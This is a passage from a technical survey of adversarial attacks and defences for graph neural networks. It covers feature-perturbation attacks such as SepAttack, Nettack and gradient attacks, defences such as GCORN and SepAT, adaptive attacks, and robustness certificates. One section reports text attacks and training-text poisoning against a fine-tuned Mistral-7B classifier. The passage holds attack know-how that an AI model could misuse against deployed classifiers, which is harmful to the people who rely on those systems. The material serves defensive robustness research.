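A similar bound for features is easy to derive. If the features change by e, the first hidden layer moves by at most ‖W₁‖ ‖e‖. Two Gaussian distributions with variance β whose means are that far apart have a divergence of ‖W₁‖²‖e‖²/(2β), and later layers cannot increase it. Both bounds improve as β grows, but they do not measure accuracy. With enough noise, the output barely depends on the input, even without an attack.

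GCN-k, from 2022, changes which papers the network averages over. It adds a kernel, a table of how similar each pair of papers' features is, to the usual links, so a paper can draw on others with similar words even if no link joins them. This should help against false links, but corrupt features also corrupt the kernel. After 5% of Cora's entries are flipped, two papers with no words in common appear to share about five by chance, while two that really share five appear to share about nine. The difference is less than two standard deviations of the chance overlap.

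RGCN, from 2019, represents each node in a hidden layer by a Gaussian distribution. The distribution's variance expresses uncertainty, and the network gives less weight to neighbours with a high variance. The same name often refers to an unrelated network for graphs with several types of link, so some papers call this one RobustGCN.

*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) describes RobustCRF, a defence that can be added to a network that is already trained. It adjusts the network's predictions on the assumption that similar inputs should receive similar predictions.

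### Five defences under the same feature attacks

Abbahaddou and colleagues compared GCORN with four other defences in 2024. One was Parseval regularisation, which adds a penalty to training that pushes the weights towards orthonormality. The table gives test accuracy on Cora in per cent, and training time in seconds:

| Model | Clean | Gaussian, ψ = 0.5 | Gaussian, ψ = 1.0 | Projected gradient | Nettack | Training time |
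|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.2 | 68.4 | 41.7 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| GCN-k | not given | 69.2 | 46.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 1.8 |
| RGCN | not given | 71.6 | 52.8 | 62.5 | 63.4 | 3.2 |
| AirGNN | not given | 73.5 | 53.7 | 68.2 | 66.7 | 2.6 |
| Parseval | not given | 72.9 | 55.3 | 68.6 | 67.5 | not given |
| GCORN | 78.8 | 77.1 | 57.6 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 4.8 |

The projected-gradient attack uses the model's gradients to find feature changes, within a budget, that increase the model's error. It lowered the GCN's accuracy by 25 points and GCORN's by 8, although the two had almost the same clean accuracy. Across five graphs, GCORN ranked first in 18 of 20 comparisons.

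The gradient attack did less damage than random noise at ψ = 1.0, so its budget was probably much smaller. Abbahaddou and colleagues report this budget as a perturbation rate of 15% without saying what the percentage measures. Nettack, from the 2018 study by Zügner and colleagues, targeted only 40 papers, so each paper accounts for 2.5 percentage points. GCORN's lead over Parseval regularisation against Nettack is smaller than that.

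The setup also put AirGNN at a disadvantage. Abbahaddou and colleagues limited it to two averaging steps so that all models had the same number, while its designers used ten. In the ring example with the false value of 10, AirGNN lowers that value to 4.33 after two steps and to 1.85 after ten.

Training time depended on the graph. On a reduced version of ogbn-arxiv with 31,971 papers, GCORN took 78.4 seconds to train, hardly more than the GCN's 77.8, while RGCN took 161.6 and GCN-k 185.8. The gradient attack also did less damage on this graph, leaving the undefended GCN at 67.5% accuracy and GCORN at 68.1%.

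In an additional test under the gradient attack, EvenNet, the spectral filter that uses only even powers, scored 57.6% on Cora, slightly more than the GCN. On Citeseer it scored 37.1%, compared with 52.3% for the GCN and 65.6% for GCORN. EvenNet's robustness to false links did not carry over to attacked features on that dataset.

### Replacing the text instead of adding noise

In *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) later tested many of these models on ten graphs whose nodes have full texts. They converted the texts into features by counting words or with language-model encoders such as RoBERTa. For their main evasion attack on text, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 40% of the test texts so that each no longer matched its own class or, where possible, its neighbours' classes.

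With word-based features, the accuracies were:

| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.0 | 82.7 | 73.9 | 60.7 |
| RGCN | 86.2 | 84.0 | 73.8 | 63.8 |
| GCORN | 83.3 | 77.3 | 73.4 | 54.5 |
| APPNP | 86.2 | 80.1 | 71.9 | 38.4 |

GCORN did worse than the undefended GCN on both graphs, and lost more accuracy relative to its own clean score. GCORN limits how much the weights can amplify an error, which may help against many small changes but not when a node's text is entirely different. Tuning could also matter, since Abbahaddou and colleagues tuned the number of orthonormalisation steps for each graph, while Lei and colleagues list no GCORN-specific settings in their search.

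APPNP lost more than 33 points on Citeseer. This fits the earlier finding about fixed residuals, because APPNP keeps adding the false text back in. Lei and colleagues did not include AirGNN, so we don't know whether its adaptive residual would have prevented the loss.

RGCN did even better against TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for similar ones. Lei and colleagues chose the swaps to fool a GCN with the MiniLM encoder, then tested other models with the same encoder. On Cora, the GCN scored 57.3%, NoisyGNN's GCN version 59.4% and RGCN 76.3%. With RoBERTa features, the GCN scored 87.4% on the same altered texts, so the attack depended heavily on the attacker knowing the encoder.

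### A trade-off between text and links

Strong encoders made some simple defences against false links much more effective. GNNGuard, from 2020, ignores links between nodes whose features are too dissimilar. Under a link attack on Cora, it scored 67.2% with word-based features and 83.6% with RoBERTa, which matched its RoBERTa score on clean data. RoBERTa features separate links within a class from links between classes more clearly than word-based features do, so a similarity threshold removes more of the false links.

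The same reliance on text is a weakness when the text itself is attacked. Under the TextFooler attack with MiniLM features, GNNGuard scored 49.6% on Cora, nearly eight percentage points below the ordinary GCN.

Lei and colleagues found this trade-off across many types of model. The clearest contrast is between a GCN with word-based features and Mistral-7B, a language model that they fine-tuned to classify a node from its own text and its neighbours' texts:

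| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, links attacked | GCN, text attacked | Mistral, clean | Mistral, links attacked | Mistral, text attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.0 | 66.1 | 82.7 | 88.3 | 82.4 | 75.7 |
| Citeseer | 73.9 | 54.9 | 60.7 | 76.2 | 71.5 | 43.8 |
| PubMed | 86.8 | 80.1 | 82.0 | 95.1 | 94.7 | 72.3 |
| WikiCS | 81.9 | 20.4 | 78.5 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 51.5 |

The language model is more accurate on clean data and under link attacks, but less accurate on every graph when the text is false. On WikiCS, the text attack lowers its accuracy by 36 points and the GCN's by only three.

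Poisoning the training texts produced a similar gap. When Lei and colleagues replaced the texts of 80% of the training nodes, the fine-tuned language model lost 25% on Citeseer, while most graph networks lost 5–10%. The training nodes made up a tenth of the graph, so about 92% of all texts were unchanged. A graph network can average a training node's false text with its neighbours' texts, which are mostly correct. The language model also receives neighbouring texts, but evidently relies more on the node's own.

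To reduce the trade-off, Lei and colleagues built SFT-auto, which applies the idea of repairing only corrupt nodes. They trained a language model on normal texts, on texts swapped with those of another class and labelled as attacked, and on nodes with their own text removed. When the model flags a text as attacked, it ignores that text and classifies the node from its neighbours. It also removes suspicious links. SFT-auto was more consistent across text and link attacks than the other models.

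The detector depends on the language model's ability to read the text. In Lei and colleagues' tests, SFT-auto detected false texts 6.2 to 17.4 times as well as the same pipeline with a GCN. The main test favours the detector, because the attack produces texts that clash with the node's neighbours and the training examples teach the model to look for such clashes. A false text that matches the class of most neighbours would be harder to detect.

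## Attacks on what the filter lets through

An attacker who knows a filter can choose corruption that the filter preserves. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) works out the best such choice against a simplified model of a GCN.

### The worst change to a GCN's features

Suppose an attacker adds a table of changes ΔX to the features of a trained two-layer GCN. ReLU makes the effect hard to calculate, so Mafi and colleagues leave it out. The class scores then change by

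Â² ΔX W,

where W = W₀W₁ combines the weights of the two layers. The attacker wants to make this change as large as possible, as measured by its largest singular value. The budget is γ, an upper limit on the sum of the squared entries of ΔX. Each flipped 0/1 feature adds 1 to that sum, so γ also limits the number of flips, but the simplified problem allows fractional changes too.

Any ΔX is a sum of terms vᵢεᵢᵀ, where vᵢ is an eigenvector of Â and εᵢ lists how much of that pattern the attacker adds to each feature. If Â multiplies pattern i by aᵢ, the scores change by

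Σᵢ aᵢ² vᵢ (εᵢᵀ W).

The graph enters only through the patterns and the numbers aᵢ, and the learned weights only through W. The attacker can therefore choose the best pattern and the best feature direction separately. On a connected graph, aᵢ reaches 1 only at frequency 0, so a change in any other pattern arrives weakened. The best feature direction is w₁, the one that W stretches most, by a factor σ₁. The optimal change is

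ΔX* = √γ v₁ w₁ᵀ,

where v₁ has length one and its value at node i is proportional to √(dᵢ + 1). It changes the scores by √γ σ₁. (A short proof is that the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. This gives √γ σ₁ as an upper limit, and ΔX* reaches it.) Mafi and colleagues call this factorisation the separation principle and the resulting attack SepAttack.

On the ring of four papers, v₁ is the constant pattern, so with γ = 4 the attacker adds w₁ to every paper's features. Two rounds of averaging leave this change intact but would cut an equally large change in the alternating pattern to a ninth of its size. When nodes have different numbers of links, the attack changes well-connected nodes more. The change to a survey article with 99 links is about seven times as large as the change to a paper with one link.

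Since v₁ is positive at every node, the attack pushes the class scores of all papers in the same direction. If the push is strong enough, the model assigns every paper to the same class.

### The same derivation for other filters

Mafi and colleagues did not test framelet networks, but their derivation extends to any spectral filter. Replacing Â² with g(L) = U g(Λ) Uᵀ gives

‖g(L) ΔX W‖ ≤ maxₖ |g(λₖ)| · √γ · σ₁.

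The attacker reaches this limit with ΔX = √γ uₖw₁ᵀ, where uₖ is a pattern for which |g| is largest. The worst change to the features, at least without ReLU and thresholds, is therefore at the frequency where the filter's response is greatest. For EvenNet's simplest filter, (1 − λ)², that frequency is 0 or, on the ring, 2. For the basic mid-pass filter, it is 1.

QUFG resisted noise above its cut-off, but an attacker can use changes below it. An ideal cut-off also gives the attacker more choice than a GCN does, because it passes many patterns at full strength, while a GCN passes only one. This matters if the attacker controls only a few nodes. On the ring, a change of size 1 to paper 1 alone shrinks to 0.87 after a filter deletes frequency 2, and to 0.58 after one GCN step.

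In UFG, a change at frequency 0 produces no high-pass coefficients, so the threshold doesn't remove it. (UFG's learned multipliers differ between nodes, so after training the worst pattern may not be exactly v₁.) AirGNN's denoising step can't correct the change either, because it penalises differences between neighbours, and adding a multiple of v₁ to its input shifts its output by the same amount.

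A defender could delete frequency 0 from the features with little loss. The pattern at this frequency depends only on node degree, so it carries little information about class, and a constant term in the classifier can largely replace it. The attacker can then use the next frequency, which is hard to delete. On a ring of 100 papers, two GCN layers weaken the lowest non-zero frequency by only 0.3%. If papers 1 to 50 belong to one class and the rest to another, the two patterns at that frequency hold about 81% of the energy that separates the classes, so a low-pass filter that removed them would remove most of the useful signal.

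An attack at that frequency could also do more harm than SepAttack. With two equal classes, pushing all papers into one class still leaves half the predictions correct, but pushing each half of the ring towards the other half's class could make nearly all the predictions wrong.

### How much accuracy the attack costs

Mafi and colleagues attacked trained two-layer GCNs, so these are evasion tests. They give the budget as δ, the square root of γ, and the largest value was 10. They ran the attack on the standard split and on a split that used 10% of papers for training. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

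| Graph | Standard split, clean | Standard split, attacked | 10% split, clean | 10% split, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7 | 16.0 | 82.6 | 65.4 |
| Citeseer | 69.9 | 15.4 | 74.6 | 62.1 |
| PubMed | 78.1 | 40.6 | 86.1 | 42.4 |

On Cora, the same attack with the same budget lowered accuracy by 67 points in one experiment and 17 in the other. The split alone is unlikely to explain this difference, since clean accuracy was almost identical, but row normalisation could, because it shrinks the features relative to the attack. Cora's 49,216 ones give the original feature table a norm of 222, so a change of size 10 is 4.5% of that norm. If each row sums to one, the norm is only about 12, and the same change is about 80% of it. The paper does not state whether either experiment normalised the features.

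The attack on Cora and Citeseer also adds small fractions of words to nearly every entry in the table. Someone editing a paper's text can only add or remove whole words, so they could not achieve the 16.0%.

PubMed's accuracy stopped falling near 40%, which fits the prediction that every paper ends up in one class, because each of its two larger classes holds about 40% of the papers. Attacks that follow the model's gradients do not have this limitation. On the 10% split, with Cora-ML added, the GCN lost the following number of points:

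| Graph | SepAttack | One gradient step | Projected gradient, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 17.2 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| Citeseer | 12.5 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| Cora-ML | 57.4 | 50.0 | 76.2 |
| PubMed | 43.7 | 47.8 | 64.1 |

The 40-step attack did more damage than SepAttack on all four graphs and reduced accuracy on PubMed to 22.0%, well below the share of nodes in either of the two larger classes. SepAttack causes the largest possible change in a network without ReLU, but the largest change doesn't necessarily produce the most wrong predictions. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) had already found such a gap in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*. As they strengthened their feature attack, the classification loss kept rising after the misclassification rate had stopped rising.

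Random changes of the same size as SepAttack's lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points. SepAttack does more damage mainly because of its feature direction. On Cora, W has 1,433 rows but only seven columns, so on average 0.5% of a random feature direction's energy can affect the scores. Degree has a smaller effect. When Mafi and colleagues kept w₁ but changed every paper equally, the attack caused 3 to 10 points less misclassification at the largest budget. Moving all papers in the same direction evidently matters more than moving well-connected papers further.

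They also attacked GCNs on Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell, three small graphs of university web pages with weak homophily. The GCNs' average misclassification rate was 6.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher under SepAttack than under the best gradient attack, though they already misclassified 38% to 60% of pages without an attack.

The explanation offered for these results contains an error. Mafi and colleagues report that the largest eigenvalue of the normalised adjacency matrix is 2.23 to 2.30 on these graphs, compared with about 1 on the citation graphs. Symmetric normalisation of an undirected graph cannot produce eigenvalues above 1, and their own proof places all the eigenvalues between −1 and 1. They may have left the web links directed and reported the largest singular value, which can then exceed 1. If so, v₁ would no longer be the worst pattern, and the theorem would not apply.

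### Attackers with less access

The full SepAttack requires control of every node's features and knowledge of the model's weights. A more realistic attacker might want to change the prediction for a single paper t. Without ReLU, the best change is again the product of a graph factor and a feature factor. The graph factor at each node the attacker controls is proportional to that node's weight in t's average, which is the corresponding entry of Â². The feature factor is the column of W for the wrong class minus the column for the true class. To attack 0/1 features, Mafi and colleagues flip the entries with the highest products.

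They compared this version with Nettack and with IG-Attack, which scores each possible flip by averaging gradients along a path, on 40 correctly classified papers per graph. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed after five flips per target:

| Graph | Flipped features | SepAttack | Nettack | IG-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | The target's own | 23.0 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| Cora | Its neighbours' | 19.0 | 16.5 | not given |
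| Citeseer | The target's own | 19.5 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| Citeseer | Its neighbours' | 15.5 | 10.0 | not given |

SepAttack took about 5 milliseconds per target on Cora, compared with about 350 milliseconds for Nettack and 154 seconds for IG-Attack. Its higher success rate is weaker evidence for the separation principle, because Nettack maximises the same quantity when only the target's own words can change. With the same weights and no extra restrictions, the two attacks should choose the same words. Mafi and colleagues class their attack as having full knowledge of the model and Nettack as scoring changes on a substitute model, which probably explains part of the gap in success rates. More than three quarters of the predictions on Cora were unchanged after five flips, even when the attack had full knowledge.

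An attacker with no limit on the size of the change can do much more from a single node. Takahashi (2020), in *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*, changed the features of one node up to two links from the target, keeping every entry between 0 and 1. The method searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong class, and it prefers nodes whose influence has to compete with few other neighbours along the way. It succeeded for 99% of targets on Cora-ML and Citeseer. (Despite the word "poisoning" in the title, the model is already trained, so this is an evasion attack.)

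Ma and colleagues considered attackers, such as the operators of a few fake accounts, who don't know the model's weights and can't reach the best-connected nodes. Their method chooses nodes by how often short random walks from all over the graph end at them. It then spreads the choices out, because attacking a second node achieves little if it mostly affects predictions that are already wrong. A follow-up, *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021), builds the feature change from the average gradients of 20 GCNs that the attacker trains separately, and adds it to 1% of nodes.

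SepAttack can also do without the target's weights if a change designed for one model works on another. Mafi and colleagues designed changes for a GCN and applied them to GAT, GraphSAGE, APPNP and JKNet, a network that combines the outputs of several layers. On Cora-ML and PubMed, whose features are continuous, these networks lost 97.5% to 103.8% as much accuracy as the GCN. On 0/1 features, the attack transferred much less well. These are the losses as a percentage of the GCN's own:

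| Graph and attack | GAT | GraphSAGE | APPNP | JKNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, SepAttack | 50 | 27 | 52 | 73 |
| Cora, projected gradient | 79 | 75 | 76 | 92 |
| Citeseer, SepAttack | 22 | 31 | 20 | 43 |
| Citeseer, projected gradient | 66 | 77 | 64 | 88 |

They attribute this to different networks learning nearly the same w₁ from continuous features but not from 0/1 features. The strength of the attack may matter too. On PubMed, SepAttack cut the GCN's accuracy to nearly that of a model that puts every paper in one class, and any other network that collapsed in this way would lose about as much. Such a collapse cannot be the whole reason, since the projected-gradient attack lowered accuracy well below that level and still transferred almost fully.

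### Training against the worst change

The closed formula also makes a defence cheaper. In adversarial training, the network learns from corrupted examples, and finding the worst corruption usually takes many gradient steps for each training step. SepAT, the defence that Mafi and colleagues pair with SepAttack, uses ΔX* instead. It adds this penalty to the training loss:

(α/n) Σᵤ (‖f(X + ΔX*)ᵤ − f(X)ᵤ‖² + ‖f(X − ΔX*)ᵤ − f(X)ᵤ‖²).

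The sum runs over the n labelled papers, f is the network's output, and α is 0.25. The penalty includes both signs because ReLU can respond very differently to positive and negative changes. The weights change during training, so SepAT recomputes w₁ at every step. It also raises δ from 0 to 10 over the first 50 passes through the data, because the full penalty made early training unstable.

Penalising σ₁ directly would not work, because σ₁ can shrink without making any prediction safer, as can the robustness bound of Abbahaddou and colleagues. Halving W halves the attack's effect, but it also halves the gaps between the class scores, so the attack still changes the same predictions.

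On the standard split at δ = 10, SepAT gave these accuracies:

| Graph | SepAT, clean | Ordinary GCN, attacked | SepAT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.2 | 16.0 | 41.3 |
| Citeseer | 68.2 | 15.4 | 33.2 |
| PubMed | 75.9 | 40.6 | 42.6 |

SepAT lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 to 2.2 points and raised accuracy under attack by 25 points on Cora and 18 on Citeseer. Its accuracy under attack is still well below that of DeepWalk, which uses only the links and scores 67.2% on Cora and 43.2% on Citeseer.

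The gain on PubMed was only two points. Mafi and colleagues attribute this to the weight factor causing only a quarter of the damage there, but the two factors multiply, so the damage can't be divided between them. It's more likely that even the weakened attack was strong enough to push nearly all papers into one class.

Mafi and colleagues tested SepAT only against SepAttack, the change it trains on. They did not try the 40-step gradient attack, which had done more damage to the ordinary GCN. An attacker could also use the second-strongest feature direction or another low-frequency pattern, and the paper lists such attacks as untested. SepAT may offer some protection against other feature directions, because any of them can become the new w₁ during training.

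Earlier adversarial training either changed each node's features independently or defended against false links. For example, *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) perturbs the graph's eigenvalues and eigenvectors to imitate link attacks. This prepares a network for changes in the filter's patterns, while SepAT, despite its similar name, prepares it for a signal the filter passes.

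### Testing a defence with an attacker who knows it

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) chose seven well-known defences against false links before running any experiments, then designed an attack for each. By their overall measure, the defences were on average 40% less robust to these attacks than to attacks designed for an ordinary GCN, and almost half of them did worse than a GCN with no defence.

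SVD-GCN, which replaces the graph with a low-rank approximation, failed most completely. The approximation removed many of the links that non-adaptive attacks added. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead scored each possible link by how much of it the approximation would keep, and used those scores to guide the attack. On Cora-ML, accuracy fell below 24% when the attacker could change 2% of the links. They took three days to develop the first working version of this attack, and half an hour to develop the one against Jaccard-GCN, which deletes links between papers with few words in common.

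These attacks changed only links, so their results do not show how the same defences handle corrupt features. Of the seven defences, only SVD-GCN also filtered the features, again by low-rank approximation. In preliminary tests, Mujkanovic and colleagues found no considerable gain over a GCN, even against feature attacks designed without regard to the defence. A low-rank filter would also have difficulty removing the change SepAttack makes. Word features are never negative, so the strongest pattern in the feature table has the same sign for all papers, and it overlaps with v₁.

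Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, tested adaptive feature attacks on GraphAny, a model that applies fixed graph filters and can classify nodes on new graphs without retraining. The attack cut correct predictions by 87% on Cora, 92% on Citeseer and 98% on PubMed. A version that changed only about four entries per node cut them by 52%, while random changes of the same kind cut them by at most 5%.

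They then added two defences. Standardisation rescales the model's internal representation, and randomised smoothing averages predictions over noisy copies. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions that a weaker attack removed:

| Defence | No defence | Attack that ignores the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | 38 | 11 | 39 |
| Randomised smoothing | 38 | 19 | 31 |

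Standardisation gave no protection once the attacker computed gradients through it, though it had looked like the better defence until then. Deleting frequency 0 has a similar problem. Kumar and Mishra found that standardisation in another model, ZeroG, cancels a shift that all nodes share, but an adaptive attacker can use a different kind of change.

Detecting the attack worked better than correcting it. A test of how far GraphAny's internal values lay from their usual range identified attacked inputs almost perfectly. An attacker who adapted to the test could partly evade it, but only with a weaker attack that removed 12% of correct predictions instead of 37%. The attackers in these experiments could change any node's features and did not have to make the changes look plausible, so the measured damage is closer to an upper limit than to what would be expected in practice.

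Researchers disagree about whether feature attacks deserve this much attention. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) says they have limited effect on ordinary graph networks and gives this as the reason no defences are known. Abbahaddou calls them very effective and the shortage of defences a significant gap. The claim that no defences are known goes too far, since AirGNN and GCORN were both designed for corrupt features. Much of the disagreement stems from the attacker's budget. On Cora, flipping five words changes few predictions, while small coordinated changes to every paper can change most of them.

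Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested their framelet networks with an adaptive attack. The soft thresholding in these networks has a slope of zero for small coefficients, so gradients give an attack no information about how to change them, and it may fail for that reason alone. Mujkanovic and colleagues dealt with similar steps in other defences by leaving them out when computing gradients and restoring them when measuring accuracy. The same approach should work for UFG and QUFG, starting from changes at frequency 0 and at the lowest non-zero frequencies.

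The attack should also try to shrink the gap between the true class's score and the highest score of any wrong class, since a higher training loss does not always mean more errors. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend label propagation as the comparison model that ignores the features. It spreads the known labels along the links.

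## What can be proved about corrupted features

A defence that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certificate rules this out for a single prediction by proving that no corruption within a stated budget can change it. An attack such as SepAttack can only show that some corruption does change a prediction. GCORN's bound on expected robustness limits how far the output moves, but the predicted class may still change.

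Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that a model classifies correctly and whose predictions have a certificate. Both conditions are needed because a wrong prediction can also have a certificate. A certificate covers only the kind of corruption it was computed for, and only up to its budget. Most certificates are also incomplete, meaning they bound the worst case without finding it exactly, so a node without a certificate may still be safe.

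### Why poisoning is harder to certify

A certificate against evasion only has to bound the output of one known network, whereas under poisoning, training on each corrupted feature table produces a different network. Cora's feature table has 3.9 million entries, so flipping one entry can produce that many different training sets, and flipping two can produce about 7.5 trillion. These counts include flips on unlabelled papers, which can also alter training.

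The attacker's problem has two levels, with training as the inner one. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues point out in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) that such problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

### Bounding the worst flips after training

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) gave the first certificate for graph networks, covering evasion attacks on 0/1 features. The attacker may flip at most q features on any one node and at most Q in total. In a two-layer GCN, only flips on nodes within two links of the target node can affect its prediction. The method computes a lower bound on the smallest possible gap between the predicted class's score and that of each other class. If the bound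 is positive for every other class, the prediction is certified.

Without ReLU, the effects of the flips add up. On the ring of four papers, two rounds of averaging give paper 1 a weight of 1/3 in its own score and each other paper a weight of 2/9. Suppose the gap is 1, and several absent words would each lower it by 0.9 at full weight. Adding one of them to paper 1 then lowers the gap by 0.3, and adding one to another paper lowers it by 0.2. With q = 1 and Q = 4, the worst attack adds one word to each paper and lowers the gap by 0.9, so the prediction has a certificate. With q = 2 and the same Q, the attacker can add two words to paper 1 and two to the other papers, which lowers the gap by 1 and closes it.

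ReLU makes the exact minimum hard to find, so Zügner and Günnemann replaced it with a looser condition. They first compute the lowest value R and the highest value S that each hidden unit's input can take within the budget. If R is negative and S positive, they allow the output h for an input a to be any number that satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h(S − R) ≤ S(a − R).

For R = −1 and S = 3, an input of 0 may produce any output from 0 to 0.75, although ReLU would give 0. The extra outputs can only help the attacker, so a gap that stays positive under the looser condition also stays positive in the real network.

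They also allow fractional flips, which turns the search into a linear program. They prove that this program always has an optimal solution with whole flips, so this second relaxation does not loosen the bound. Any feasible solution of the program's dual, a companion maximisation problem, gives a lower bound on the gap. A good default solution to the dual takes about as much computation as evaluating the network once per class.

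The same calculation also identifies the flips likely to do the most harm. If the real network changes its prediction after those flips, the node is provably not robust. For some nodes, this method proves neither that they are robust nor that they aren't.

Zügner and Günnemann set q to 1% of the number of features, which is about 29 flips per paper on Cora-ML and 37 on Citeseer. In ordinarily trained networks, they could certify few nodes as robust, and they proved that many others were not robust even with small budgets. Nodes whose neighbours mostly shared their class tended to be more robust.

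They then used the bound in training, adding a penalty whenever the guaranteed gap is too small to give a labelled node's true class a worst-case probability of 90%. For unlabelled nodes, the target is 60% for the class the network currently predicts, so that training does not make wrong predictions overconfident. This raised robustness by a factor of up to four, with little loss of accuracy. The penalty covers every set of flips within the budget, whereas SepAT trains against one calculated change.

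### Certifying a vote over random flips

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without examining the network's weights. It makes many randomly altered copies of the feature table, runs the network on each, and predicts the class with the most votes. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the original network's prediction.

Equal flip probabilities work poorly for sparse word features, because nearly all flips add false words. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann, 2020) therefore uses one probability for turning a 0 into a 1 and another for turning a 1 into a 0. If these are 1% and 60%, an average Cora paper keeps about 7 of its 18 words and gains about 14 false ones.

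Suppose that 90% of the votes are for the correct class, and an attacker adds one word to one paper. The word appears in 1% of the random copies of the clean table and in 40% of the copies of the corrupted table. Otherwise, the two sets of copies have the same distribution. In the worst case, all the correct votes come from copies without the word. These make up 99% of the clean copies but only 60% of the corrupted ones, so the share of correct votes falls to

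0.9 × 0.60/0.99 = 54.5%.

The correct class still has a majority, so no single added word can change the prediction, whichever word and paper the attacker chooses. The same reasoning gives these results for other attacks:

| Attack | Lowest share of correct votes, starting from 90% | Starting share needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one word | 83.5% | 69.7% |
| Delete two words | 72.8% | 81.6% |
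| Add one word | 54.5% | 82.5% |
| Add two words | 33.1% | 98.6% |

With equal flip probabilities, certifying a prediction with a 90% share against one added word would require flipping more than a sixth of all entries. That would add about 236 false words to an average Cora paper, and the network would probably not reach a 90% share with that much noise.

In practice, the defender estimates the share of correct votes from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for the correct class, the true share is at least about 87.6% with 99% confidence. One added word could then lower the share to 53% at worst, which is still a majority, so the certificate holds with 99% confidence.

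Smoothing can also give guarantees against poisoning if each random copy is used to train a separate network as well as to make a prediction. A sample of 1,000 votes then requires training 1,000 networks.

### Replacing training with a support vector machine

Gosch and colleagues found a way to certify against feature poisoning without training a network for each corruption. Their method, QPCert, uses the neural tangent kernel, a table that describes how a very wide network learns. Its entry for nodes i and j is

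Qᵢⱼ = E⟨∇f(i), ∇f(j)⟩,

where ∇f(i) is the gradient of the output at node i with respect to the weights, and the average is over random starting weights. A large entry means that a training step on node j also changes the output at node i considerably.

In an infinitely wide network, this table stays constant during training. If the network also uses a particular loss, the soft-margin loss, training gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. For labels y of +1 or −1, the predicted class of node t is the sign of

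Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ Q_tᵢ.

The sum runs over the labelled nodes, and training chooses a number αᵢ between 0 and a constant C for each of them. Corrupted features can influence the result only through Q. QPCert uses this in three steps:

1. Replace the inner training problem with the equations and inequalities that its solution must satisfy. The support vector machine's training problem is convex, so these conditions identify exactly the same solutions.
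2. Turn the either-or conditions among them into linear ones by adding 0/1 variables. For example, one condition requires either αᵢ or a second variable to be zero.
3. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each entry of Q can take within the attacker's budget. Replace each product αⱼQᵢⱼ with a variable that can take any value between the corresponding limits.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve. If even the attacker's best solution leaves the sign unchanged, the prediction has a certificate. The third step makes the certificate incomplete, because it lets each entry of Q vary independently, whereas a real change to one node's features alters many entries together.

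With m labelled nodes, the program has (m + 1)² + 5m variables, of which 2m are binary. That is 541 variables (40 binary) for 20 labelled nodes, and 20,581 (280 binary) for the standard 140 labelled nodes in Cora.

The proof for infinite width holds only approximately for finite networks. With high probability, the output of a network with h hidden units differs from that of the infinite-width network by at most on the order of ln(h)/√h. Increasing h from 16, as in many GCNs, to 1,000 shrinks this expression only by a factor of about three. Gosch and colleagues ran all their experiments in the infinite-width limit.

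### What the tangent-kernel certificate found

They used sentence embeddings of 384 numbers as features for papers in Cora-ML. The attacker can alter the features of a chosen share of nodes, and each number can change by at most δ. (They also tested budgets on the total change per node.) Most experiments used graphs with two classes:

| Graph | Nodes | Labelled nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes of Cora-ML | 1,235 | 20 |
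| Two classes of WikiCS | 4,660 | 20 |
| Artificial graphs | 200 | 80 |

The certified accuracies appear only as curves, but the comparisons between models are clear. When the attacker could alter every labelled node, all the graph networks had higher certified accuracy than a network that ignored the links. When the attacker could alter 10% of the unlabelled nodes on the two-class Cora-ML graph, nearly all the graph networks still did better than the network that ignored the links for δ up to about 0.1. That network does not use unlabelled nodes in training, so poisoning them cannot affect its weights.

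Extra links helped against weak poisoning but hurt against strong poisoning. On the artificial graphs, they began to hurt at δ = 0.05, measured relative to the distance between the two classes' average features. This is plausible because averaging over more neighbours dilutes a small error but also exposes each node to more corrupt neighbours.

APPNP spreads predictions along links using a method based on Google's PageRank, and its setting α controls how much of its own prediction each node keeps. On the two-class Cora-ML graph with poisoned unlabelled nodes, a higher α lowered certified accuracy for δ below about 0.1 and raised it for larger δ. Relying more on neighbours is therefore better when their errors are small. The experiments do not show whether APPNP or the GCN is better in general.

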